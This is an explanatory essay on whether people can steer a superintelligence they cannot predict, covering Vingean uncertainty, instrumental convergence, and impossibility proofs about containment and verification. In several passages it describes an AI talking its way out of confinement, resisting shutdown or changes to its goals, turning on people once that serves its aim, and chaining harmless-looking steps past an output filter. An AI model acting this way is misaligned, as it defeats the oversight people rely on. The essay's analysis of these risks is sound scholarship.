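# Steering a superintelligence away from feared outcomes without being able to predict it

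## What it means to steer something you cannot predict

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design a better successor, and people would soon fall far behind. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*).

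Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, uses a stricter definition, in which a superintelligence outperforms every human on every cognitive problem. "Nearly all" is enough here, because even if a system still lost to people at a few crafts, they could not predict in detail what a mind much more capable than theirs would do. Whether they can still make the worst outcomes less likely is a separate question, and conflating the two causes much confusion.

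### The terms

A feared outcome is a broad class of futures that people want to avoid. Human extinction, for example, could happen in many ways, and the aim is to avoid all of them. Extinction may not be the worst such outcome. Vinge worried about a world that keeps human-like minds for narrow work, so single-minded that they would be considered mentally ill today.

A lever is anything people can change, in the system or around it, that shifts the odds of an outcome. Examples include training data, a law, or the decision to wait a year.

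Alignment is harder to define. Roughly, a system is aligned when its aims fit with what people want. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collected more than thirty definitions of alignment and related terms. One of them, Worley's, is precise enough to state formally. Let U_H(x) be the value a human puts on option x, and U_A(x) the value the AI puts on it. The AI is aligned with the human if, for every pair of options x and y, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y). In words, the AI never reverses the human's ranking of two options. A single reversed pair fails this test, yet very few pairs include a catastrophe. A system could disagree with people about many small matters and still rank human extinction last, or agree with them about nearly everything and still rank extinction wrongly.

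Steering a system is different from predicting it, controlling it or guaranteeing an outcome. Predicting a system in detail means saying in advance which actions it will take. Steering it means using a lever that changes the odds of some outcome. A lever steers away from a feared outcome F when P(F | people use the lever) < P(F | they do not). This definition does not require predicting the system's individual actions. Partial steering lowers the probability of F without bringing it to zero. Controlling a system, in the strong sense, means choosing the outcome and reliably getting it. A guarantee is a proof or near-certainty, obtained beforehand, that F will not occur.

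Containing a system means limiting what it can reach, whatever its goals. Yampolskiy classes this as "capability control" (restricted environments, off-switches, tripwires) and distinguishes it from "motivational control", which means building a system that has no motivation to do harm. He reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary. Vinge explained why by imagining a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get a year of thought for about every 32 seconds of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that within a few of those years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He was no more hopeful about building strict rules into the machine's mind, because he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition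 would favour the rivals.

This is a strong argument against containment as a permanent solution. It is a much weaker argument against using containment as one of several measures, because a system that escapes after six months has still been contained for six months.

### A parent and a child

Parents steer a child's life without being able to predict it. No parent can say what a newborn will be doing on a given afternoon thirty years later, and a child who turns out much cleverer than both parents is even harder to predict. Yet over about twenty years, parents change the odds that the child drowns, becomes an addict, or grows up cruel.

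Parents' methods differ a lot in strength. A lock on the medicine cabinet almost always stops a three-year-old but rarely stops a teenager. A direct order controls one act, and only while the parent is in the room. Swimming lessons lower the chance of drowning in every lake the child will ever visit, including ones the parent has never heard of. Raising a child to care about other people affects the widest range of situations, but it is also the method whose results parents can be least sure of.

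In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) rely on the same comparison with raising a child when they recommend teaching a machine ethics in stages. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities like a person's.) They argue that lectures on abstract justice would be wasted on a learner that does not yet understand sharing. They also recognize a limit to the comparison. Human empathy comes partly from being held as an infant, breathing in time with other people, and other bodily experiences that a machine starts without. Two more differences seem at least as serious. Parents can draw on the experience of billions of earlier childhoods, but nobody has a previous superintelligence to learn from. A badly raised child can also rarely harm more than a few people, while a superintelligence could harm far more. Raising children therefore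 shows that steering without detailed prediction is possible and comes in degrees, but not how much anyone could steer a superintelligence.

### From the opaque wall to tilted odds

The claim that people cannot foresee what will happen once greater-than-human minds exist began with a rejected short story. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had published "Bookworm, Run!" and saw that the important sequel would be about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried to write something similar, but the editor John Campbell turned it down. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of Campbell's reply: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

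Vinge turned that lesson into a general thesis in 1993, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, they will build still greater minds even faster, and at that point "our models must be discarded". He called this point the Singularity and thought science-fiction writers had been the first to encounter it, as "an opaque wall across the future".

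The wall has two parts, speed and a difference in kind. Vinge called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly superhuman". Such a mind would outrun its observers, though they could perhaps follow its reasoning if they had long enough. He illustrated the difference in kind with a dog's mind, doubting that it would produce any human insight even if it ran at enormous speed for a thousand years. If a superintelligence is to people as people are to dogs, more time would not help them understand it. In 1998 Hal Finney, writing to the Extropians email list, considered an even bleaker version, in which such minds are to humans as humans are to insects and trying to understand them would be hopeless. The insect analogy proves too much, because people, unlike insects, have concepts of goals and agents.

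Vinge himself did not treat the wall as a reason to give up. He wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" because they start the process. He compared this to setting off an avalanche and conceded that the right nudge might not be clear. This problem is more serious than his tone suggests, because if every model fails beyond the wall, so does any model people would use to choose the nudge.

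Others hoped for stronger assurance than a nudge could give. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, introduced the term "Friendly AI" in 2001 for advanced systems that act to benefit humans, and in 2006 he discussed designs that might be proved friendly, either mathematically or by very rigorous verbal argument. Goertzel and Pitt list three obstacles to such a proof. It would probably require large advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also require a formal definition of friendliness, and moral philosophers have tried for centuries to formalise human morality without success. Finally, if the proof depended on facts about the physical world, it would require a formal description of that world, and physics does not yet have a complete and consistent theory.

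Hugo de Garis was at the opposite extreme, trying to build artificial brains while predicting that they would lead to disaster. In *The Artilect War*, he predicts that humanity will split over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than a person, and that the resulting war will kill billions. He has the opponents of building, whom he calls Terrans, argue that engineers will have to evolve artilects because nobody could design anything so complex by hand. Their behaviour will therefore be too complex to predict, "and therefore potentially threatening to human beings". When he asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether to build artilects anyway, they split roughly in half.

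Goertzel and Pitt take a position between these two. They judge guaranteed friendliness unachievable and instead propose nine ways to bias the odds toward it, ranging from staged ethical teaching to slowing the early phase of self-improvement. They aim for a system "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly, but they also say that the amount of bias anyone can achieve seems impossible to estimate. These statements are hard to reconcile, because nobody can know that the odds have passed one half without some estimate of them. They can still make the weaker claim that some of these methods improve the odds by an unknown amount.

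### The argument in three premises

De Garis's Terrans go from "unpredictable" to "threatening" in a single step. Laid out in full, the reasoning needs three premises.

1. People cannot predict a superintelligence in detail.
2. Controlling a system requires predicting it in detail.
3. An acceptable outcome requires control.

The first two premises imply that people cannot control a superintelligence. All three together imply that people who build one cannot get an acceptable outcome. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

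Almost everyone accepts that people cannot predict exactly what a superintelligence will do. Arbital argues for this with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. A person who could predict its every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. The exceptions are small, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

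The second premise depends on what "control" means. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win, which is what they wanted. So the premise looks false, at least for chess, if control means getting the result one chose. But control could also mean ruling out every harmful action beforehand. The premise then looks true, because people cannot list actions they have not thought of. In the real world, unlike on a chessboard, a more capable agent will find many such actions.

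The plausibility of the third premise also depends on what "control" means. If it means controlling each action, the premise is plainly too strong, since parents can raise a decent adult without controlling everything that adult does. If it means reliably getting results one can live with, the premise is much more plausible, but the second premise is then at its weakest. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning of "control", and those who rely on it should say which meaning that is.

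| Position | (1) No detailed prediction | (2) Control needs prediction | (3) Acceptable outcome needs control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial steering (Goertzel and Pitt) | accept | some deny | some deny |
| Control before building (Microsoft AI) | accept | must hope it is false | accept |
| Control is impossible (Yampolskiy) | accept | accept | accept |
| Friendly by nature (Waser) | can accept | can accept | deny |

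Anyone who defends partial steering has to reject at least one of the last two premises. Goertzel and Pitt reject the third. They give up on certainty but still think a good outcome is likely enough to work for. People who reason from the Deep Blue case reject the second.

Those who want control secured in advance keep the third premise. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an example from inside the industry, calls for containing and aligning a superintelligence constantly, "in perpetuity", and admits that no developer or safety researcher has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee its safety. If the second premise is true, the control this camp asks for can never be achieved and their demand amounts to a permanent ban, which some of them would accept.

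Yampolskiy comes closest to accepting the whole argument, though he doesn't base his conclusion on unpredictability alone. He allows that some kinds of control may work in some situations, and that people can aim for "Safer AI". But he tests control against the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that when human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

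One can also reject the third premise without wanting to steer. Goertzel and Pitt cite Waser, who argued in 2008 that friendliness is almost inevitable because greater intelligence brings greater cooperation. If he is right, attempts to steer a superintelligence hardly matter.

Denying the third premise achieves less than it seems to, because "acceptable" can describe an outcome or a gamble. An outcome can turn out well by luck, without any control, but that doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. Much of Yampolskiy's case is about the gamble, and partial steerers who answer only that things might turn out fine have not addressed it. They need to say what they are comparing the gamble with. Vinge thought that laws against such machines would merely ensure that someone else built them first, and Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban infeasible for similar reasons. If they are right, the alternative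 to a steered superintelligence is an unsteered one, and any reduction in the odds of disaster is worth having. If people are able to refrain from building one, partial steerers have to show that the reduced risk is better than having no superintelligence at all, which is much harder.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Several researchers now expect it between those dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. They give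 a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this they calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent. They also say that companies are not on track to align such a system, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

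Six days later Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave similar odds. According to Patel's (2026) summary, *Paul Christiano*, he sees a one-in-three chance, on the current trajectory, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control one.

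Other forecasters expect slower progress. In a conversation published on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put it above 50 per cent. Neither thought the difference mattered much in practice, because the world needs a sensible plan soon in either case.

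## What can be foreseen about an agent smarter than us

People might foresee something about a superintelligence even if they could not predict it in detail. Discussions of this question usually start with chess, where programs have outplayed the best humans since 1997.

### Knowing the result without the moves

Vinge's principle is Arbital's name for the argument from Deep Blue that anyone who could predict exactly what a smarter agent will do would already be that smart. The principle applies to an agent's actions but not to their result. Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure which moves an agent will make while being confident that it will win. As an agent gets more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its actions and more sure of the outcome.

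In chess, the result can be much easier to predict than the moves. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A gap of 800 points, roughly the distance from a good club player to the world's best, gives an expected score of about 0.99, which over a hundred games could mean 98 wins and two draws. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and an observer who knows only the rules can only give each a 5 per cent chance. If every move were that hard to guess, the chance of predicting forty in a row would be about 1 in 10^52. A decent player would guess better, but nobody could predict the whole sequence with a probability anywhere near 0.99.

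Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point with the chess program Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had explored the idea earlier in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), where he asked what it means for a weak player to believe that Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player can only guess the move that looks best in each position, and would guess the same move whichever grandmaster was playing. The belief therefore changes the weak player's prediction of who will win, but not of any move.

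His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, even without knowing where the trip starts. He does need to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way. One reader objected that this is unremarkable, since a thermostat set to 20°C also makes a room's temperature predictable even though nobody can say when the heating will come on. The objection is sound, and it helps show that the forecast depends on a known target and a proven ability to hit it.

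### RandomBlue

Arbital describes an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its own moves at random using the observer's probabilities, so if the observer gives a knight move 12 per cent, RandomBlue plays it 12 per cent of the time. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, yet the observer expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose. If the observer gave every move 5 per cent, RandomBlue would move completely at random, and almost any beginner could beat it.

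Two chess players can be equally unpredictable to an observer move by move, yet differ greatly in how likely they are to win. Suppose a position offers two moves, one that wins and one that loses, and the observer can't work out which is which. The observer gives each move a probability of 50 per cent, whether the player is Deep Blue or RandomBlue. Deep Blue has searched far enough to find the winning move and plays it, while RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin. After ten such positions, Deep Blue is still winning, but RandomBlue has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having chosen correctly every time.

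Deep Blue's choices, unlike RandomBlue's, depend on which moves are good, something the observer doesn't know. An observer with unlimited computing power would know the good move and assign it a probability of 100 per cent, which would make RandomBlue a copy of Deep Blue. The gap between the two players therefore measures the observer's ignorance. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* describes an earlier version of RandomBlue, built from his own guesses about Kasparov. One reader made a similar point, that the random player would be very strong if Kasparov himself supplied the probabilities.

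The comparison also separates agents from merely noisy machinery. A sceptic commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, though gravity is not intelligent. Another reader answered that someone who has the right probability for every bounce can work out from those alone that the ball will reach the bottom. With the right probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves, one would still need to know that he is trying to win to work out that he will.

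### What a surprising move means

An unexpected move from Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so it must have rated the unexpected move above the one its opponent expected. If that move looked poor to the opponent, it is probably much better than it looked. When RandomBlue, which chooses its moves at random, plays an unexpected move, this is good news for the opponent, who had good reason to think the move weak.

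To use this, an opponent has to know which kind of player is making the move, and Kasparov got that wrong. Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* recounts how Deep Blue made a bizarre move near the end of the first game of their 1997 match, which it lost. Kasparov spent the evening studying the move with his own chess computer. He concluded that Deep Blue had been trying to lure him into a long losing line, and so was thinking more deeply than he could follow. He did not win another game in the match. Deep Blue's designers later revealed that a bug had caused the move.

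Yudkowsky made a similar mistake in 2016, while AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was beating the champion Lee Sedol. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, he mocked the professionals who thought they saw errors in its play. He argued that if an expert prefers X and AlphaGo plays Y, the expert has misjudged X or Y. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added notes conceding that it was probably "superhuman with bugs", with most of its stupid-looking moves too clever for people to understand and a few that really were stupid. He still thought the original argument held for chess programs, which had been far better than human players for years.

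A baffling action is evidence of hidden skill only if observers already have good reason to think the agent is reliably stronger than they are. A system that is brilliant at some tasks and erratic at others gives them less reason to think this. They may not be able to tell a clever move from a mistake until they see the result, and in the real world that may be too late.

### Good predictions converge, aims do not

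In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering the world toward some outcome. "Steering" here refers to what the agent does to the world, not to people's attempts to steer the agent.

We can check predictions against what happens. Suppose an AI gives rain a probability of 80 per cent, and its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it reported for the actual outcome. Reporting 80 per cent earns it 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while reporting certainty of rain earns 0.8, so it learns to exaggerate. Rewarding the logarithm of the reported probability fixes this. If the AI's estimate is p and it reports q, its expected reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest when q = p. Two systems that have the same information and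 become very good at this will make much the same predictions. More data and computing power tend to correct the remaining mistakes.

Aims have no such standard. Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war want different things, and making one of them more skilled doesn't bring their aims closer together. If Anyone Builds It supports this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which roughly shows that any agent pursuing outcomes without waste acts as if it had a set of beliefs and a utility function, which ranks outcomes and sets the trade-offs between them. Observation can correct the beliefs, but the utility function could be almost anything. Trainers also have no simple score for how closely a system's aims match the ones they want that the system cannot game.

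This problem is easy to miss in chess, because the rules supply the goal. Elsewhere, let g be the probability that the system has a goal people could live with, and s the probability that it achieves whatever goal it has. Assume for simplicity that success at any other goal means disaster. The chance of disaster is then (1 − g) × s. If g is one half, a system that succeeds 10 per cent of the time carries a 5 per cent risk, and one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time carries a 49.5 per cent risk. Observers can be almost certain that the second system will achieve its goal and still have no idea whether the outcome will be acceptable. Vingean reasoning therefore supports fear as readily as hope. It also shows that influence over the goal matters more when the system is more capable. Raising g by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.1 points for the first system and 0.99 points for the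 second.

Some domains also limit what a system can achieve, however capable it is. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) points out that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until prediction fails for any intelligence. No player can plan a pinball's path beyond a few bounces, and nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about ten days ahead. This rules out the more elaborate stories about superintelligence, in which one well-chosen remark sets off a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. It offers less protection against a system that is simply better than us at ordinary tasks. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because extra intelligence adds little to long-range planning. The AI Impacts paper finds this conclusion unlikely, since people are bad at many things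 that aren't chaotic, and intelligence gives some advantage even where chaos is present.

### Three ways to learn what it wants

If the outcome depends on the agent's goal, people need some way to find out what that goal is. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, describes three in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He also defends the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, people can't tell from a system's intelligence whether its goal is to help them or to count grains of sand.

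The first way to predict what a system will do is to look at what its designers intended. If they can give it a goal that it will stably pursue, anyone who knows who is building it and what they want can predict a good deal about it before it exists. This works very well for Deep Blue, which was built to win at chess, but much less well when the goal is hard to specify. Bostrom thinks a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one whose goal is to promote human welfare.

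Successfully installing a goal may not be enough either. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants have designed humans to serve them. In one scenario, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. So they cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside the colonies and spear them, and some ants get eaten. The ants installed the drive they wanted but could not have imagined this result. We can therefore predict the outcome from the designers' intentions only if the goal they install still means what they intended when a cleverer agent pursues it.

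The second route is inheritance. Bostrom suggests that a detailed digital copy of a human brain might keep the original's motives even after upgrades made it superintelligent, but he warns that the copying or the upgrades could corrupt them. Chaotic activity in neurons can also make even an extremely accurate copy diverge from its original in under a second, according to AI Impacts. But this mostly threatens predictions of particular acts, since two copies of a kind person could spend the afternoon quite differently and both remain kind.

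Developers train today's language models on human-written text, which is a much looser kind of inheritance. Conitzer describes a possible system that imitates people extremely well but understands very little, and occasionally reveals this through an odd mistake. If a system is like that, its decent behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence of how it would behave in strange ones. Even faithful inheritance would be worrying, because human motives include ambition, and nobody has seen how a person behaves with a superintelligence's abilities.

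The third route does not require knowing the final goal. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent that survives can keep working on its goal, so it has a reason to survive. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goal, because a future self with a different goal would not pursue the present one. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources are useful for almost any goal. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to recount them, if it had nothing better to do and acquiring more had no drawbacks.

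Bostrom argues that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as preserving their goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources, but he qualifies this heavily. An agent might willingly change its goals if others could inspect them and would deal only with a trustworthy partner. An agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence. An agent with powerful rivals or primitive technology may lose more than it gains by expanding. His case is strongest for a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition. Even then, showing that an aim would be useful doesn't show that the agent will choose it over its other options, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely that is.

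Still, this is the only one of the three routes that gets more reliable as the agent gets smarter, because a smarter agent is better at recognising what serves its goal. Arbital gives the example of an engineer who finds superconducting cables inside a giant alien machine and could guess that they carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Most of what this route predicts is unwelcome. It suggests that a superintelligence would tend to resist being switched off or altered, which are two of the main things people would want to do to it. It also makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A machine devoted to calculating pi might cooperate for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and Bostrom expects it to turn on people as soon as destroying them would produce more. He also says that the thesis predicts kinds of aim but not particular acts, since a superintelligence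 might pursue even a predictable aim through physics nobody has discovered yet.

### Options people have no concepts for

That last possibility is an example of uncontainability, which *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes as being unable to hold all of an agent's possibilities in one's own mind. Yampolskiy treats the term as another name for the unpredictability of AI, which he counts among the field's impossibility results. Uncontainability depends on the setting. A novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows it won't knock the board over. An agent that can act in the world has more options. *Real is rich*, an essay on how many possibilities real situations contain, notes that a chess player could also bribe the referees, drug the opponent or switch the pieces while nobody is looking.

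People can at least understand those tricks. In the stronger form of the idea, they would not recognise the winning option even if they saw it. Arbital's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running river water through the house, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature.

*Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides of the dispute over how often a superintelligence would have such options. One argument for expecting them often is that people in the tenth century would have been no match for people in the twentieth, even though they were the same species. It would also be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter. Surprises seem especially likely in human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood. On the other side, some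 areas of science look solid. For example, no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The absence of any sign of aliens is also weak evidence against powers such as faster-than-light travel, since somebody would probably have used them to get here. These arguments only loosely limit what a superintelligence could do.

More troublingly, Conitzer concludes that people might be unable to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it obeyed them. He grants that alignment is technically feasible and then tries different versions of it on his ants. When the humans may only answer questions, they cannot explain infectious disease to the ants, and a fungus spreads unchecked. When they may act only in ways ants would recognise, they lead infected ants away from the colony but never develop an antifungal, so colonies still collapse.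 When they may do whatever the ants would want if the ants understood, a council ends up deciding how ants would feel about travelling at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because a mind that could understand the choice would no longer be an ant's.

People, unlike ants, have concepts of goals and agents, but these may not be enough to foresee what a superintelligence would do. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) stresses how limited human language is. Conitzer acknowledges that his comparison fits only a system as far above people as people are above ants. He suspects that many alignment researchers have something milder in mind, such as an AI that is far faster than people or better at engineering but still weak in other ways. He thinks such systems could be dangerous too, and that current approaches might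 work on them.

His ant example shows a gap in the chess analogy. "Kasparov wins" is a useful forecast because the rules determine whether any final position is a win, even one nobody has ever seen. "The superintelligence does what is good for people" is a much vaguer forecast, because nobody has settled how "good" applies to options nobody has thought of. Extinction is easier to judge. A colony with no living ants is dead by the ants' own standards, however it died, and people can recognise their own extinction as an outcome to avoid without listing the ways it could happen. Steering away from the worst outcomes therefore has a clearer target than steering toward the best. The anteater farms remain a problem, because no ant listing disasters would have thought of them.

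## Whether impossibility proofs rule out steering

Some researchers claim to have proved mathematically that nobody can contain, verify or predict a superintelligence. Several of these proofs rest on a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Better engineering cannot overturn a valid proof, so it matters exactly what each one rules out.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. It is easy to tell that a program that counts to ten will finish, but other programs are much harder to judge. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A short program could try every combination in turn and stop at the first counterexample. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that this program would never stop.

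The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly reports, in a finite time, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose there were one, called H. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H reports that P stops, D loops forever, and if H reports that P runs forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H reports about it, so H's report is wrong.

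Computer scientists call a type of question undecidable when no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. People can still settle particular cases, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem, and a procedure can still be right about a great many programs.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose somebody could always detect programs that double numbers. To find out whether a program M stops, they could write a new program that runs M and then doubles whatever number the user typed in. The new program doubles numbers only if M stops, so they could solve the halting problem by checking whether it doubles numbers. The same argument works for any other such property.

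### Harm that depends on whether a program stops

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to harm. They consider a procedure, Harm(R, D), that reports whether running program R on input D will harm people. The input can be as complicated as the state of the world. A second procedure would block R if Harm reports yes and let it run otherwise. Their proof that Harm cannot exist has four steps.

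1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs sealed off from the world, so running it cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine.
4. Anyone who had the procedure Harm could therefore apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

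The proof is correct, but it has little to do with intelligence. HaltHarm is a trivial program, and its harmful routine is labelled as harmful in advance. In practice, the hardest part of judging an action is often telling whether it will hurt anyone, and the theorem would hold even if people could do that perfectly.

To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. A laptop with enough memory can do that too, so the same reasoning shows that nobody can contain a laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less accept this. They point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people are confident it won't. They doubt that the same confidence is justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

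They also concede that people can look for approximate solutions, which would at best leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That falls short of a guarantee, but it would be a very good result for partial steering. A low error rate is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because it is an average over some collection of programs, and a superintelligence trying to get past the checker would not be a typical member of that collection.

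### Particular programs, and how they work

The most common reply is that nobody builds arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, and engineers have verified an operating system. The paper also rejects the added assumption, because designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program by hand, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they work through.

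One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before stopping. No procedure can identify every busy beaver, and in 2021 about forty machines with only five internal states each were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished settling the five-state case. It confirmed that the record-holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, cannot be beaten, though the general problem remains undecidable.

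CSER's reply shows that research on proving software safe is not pointless. But its argument fits hand-written software better than today's AI, because developers train large neural networks instead of writing out their rules, and they routinely let AI agents write and run code of their own. The reply also leaves open whether anyone could prove a particular superintelligence safe, since it shows only that Turing's theorem doesn't rule this out.

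Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to the use of Rice's theorem because it covers what a machine computes but not how. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Its outputs would match those of a machine that never stored the secret, but anyone watching its memory would learn it. Speed also matters, since a self-driving bus has to reach the right decision before it goes over a cliff. Fox concludes that containment, morality and intelligence probably depend partly on how a machine works, in which case Rice's theorem cannot show that they are undecidable.

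Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but this barely weakens the case against containment. He agrees that containment is undecidable if it depends only on outputs, which is how he reads Alfonseca and colleagues' definition. Their main proof also starts from the halting problem and doesn't need Rice's theorem. And a property can be undecidable even if Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. For example, "harmful and written in an even number of lines" depends on how the program is written, but anyone who could always detect this property could detect every harmful program by first adding a blank line to any program with an odd number of lines.

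Fox also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that if the task were to control a finished machine of unknown design, "we would be toast". People decide what goes into the machines they build, but Fox worries that today's opaque models are bringing people closer to the situation Russell described. This seems a more serious problem for CSER's reply than anything in computability theory.

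### Machines that always stop

If the trouble comes from programs that might never stop, designers could build only machines that always stop. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025) proposes this. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and then finishes. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle test all 2^L inputs, so whether it always behaves well is decidable. Testing them all is infeasible in practice, since even 300 bits, less than forty characters of text, allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

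Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, inspects each output, and the system replaces any that the judge rejects with a harmless dummy. The combined system can never produce an output the judge rejects, whatever the network does. The filter takes extra computing time, and the system becomes less useful whenever a dummy replaces a good answer.

Melo and colleagues consider writing a judge that captures what people want to be the main practical difficulty. The guarantee of halting can also fail when a language model runs in a loop. The model may stop after every reply, but an agent that calls it again and again may never stop. Melo and colleagues would therefore cap the total number of steps. The cap makes alignment decidable but doesn't ensure it, and a judge that looks at one output at a time can still approve twenty innocent-looking steps that add up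 to a harmful plan.

### When the system rewrites itself

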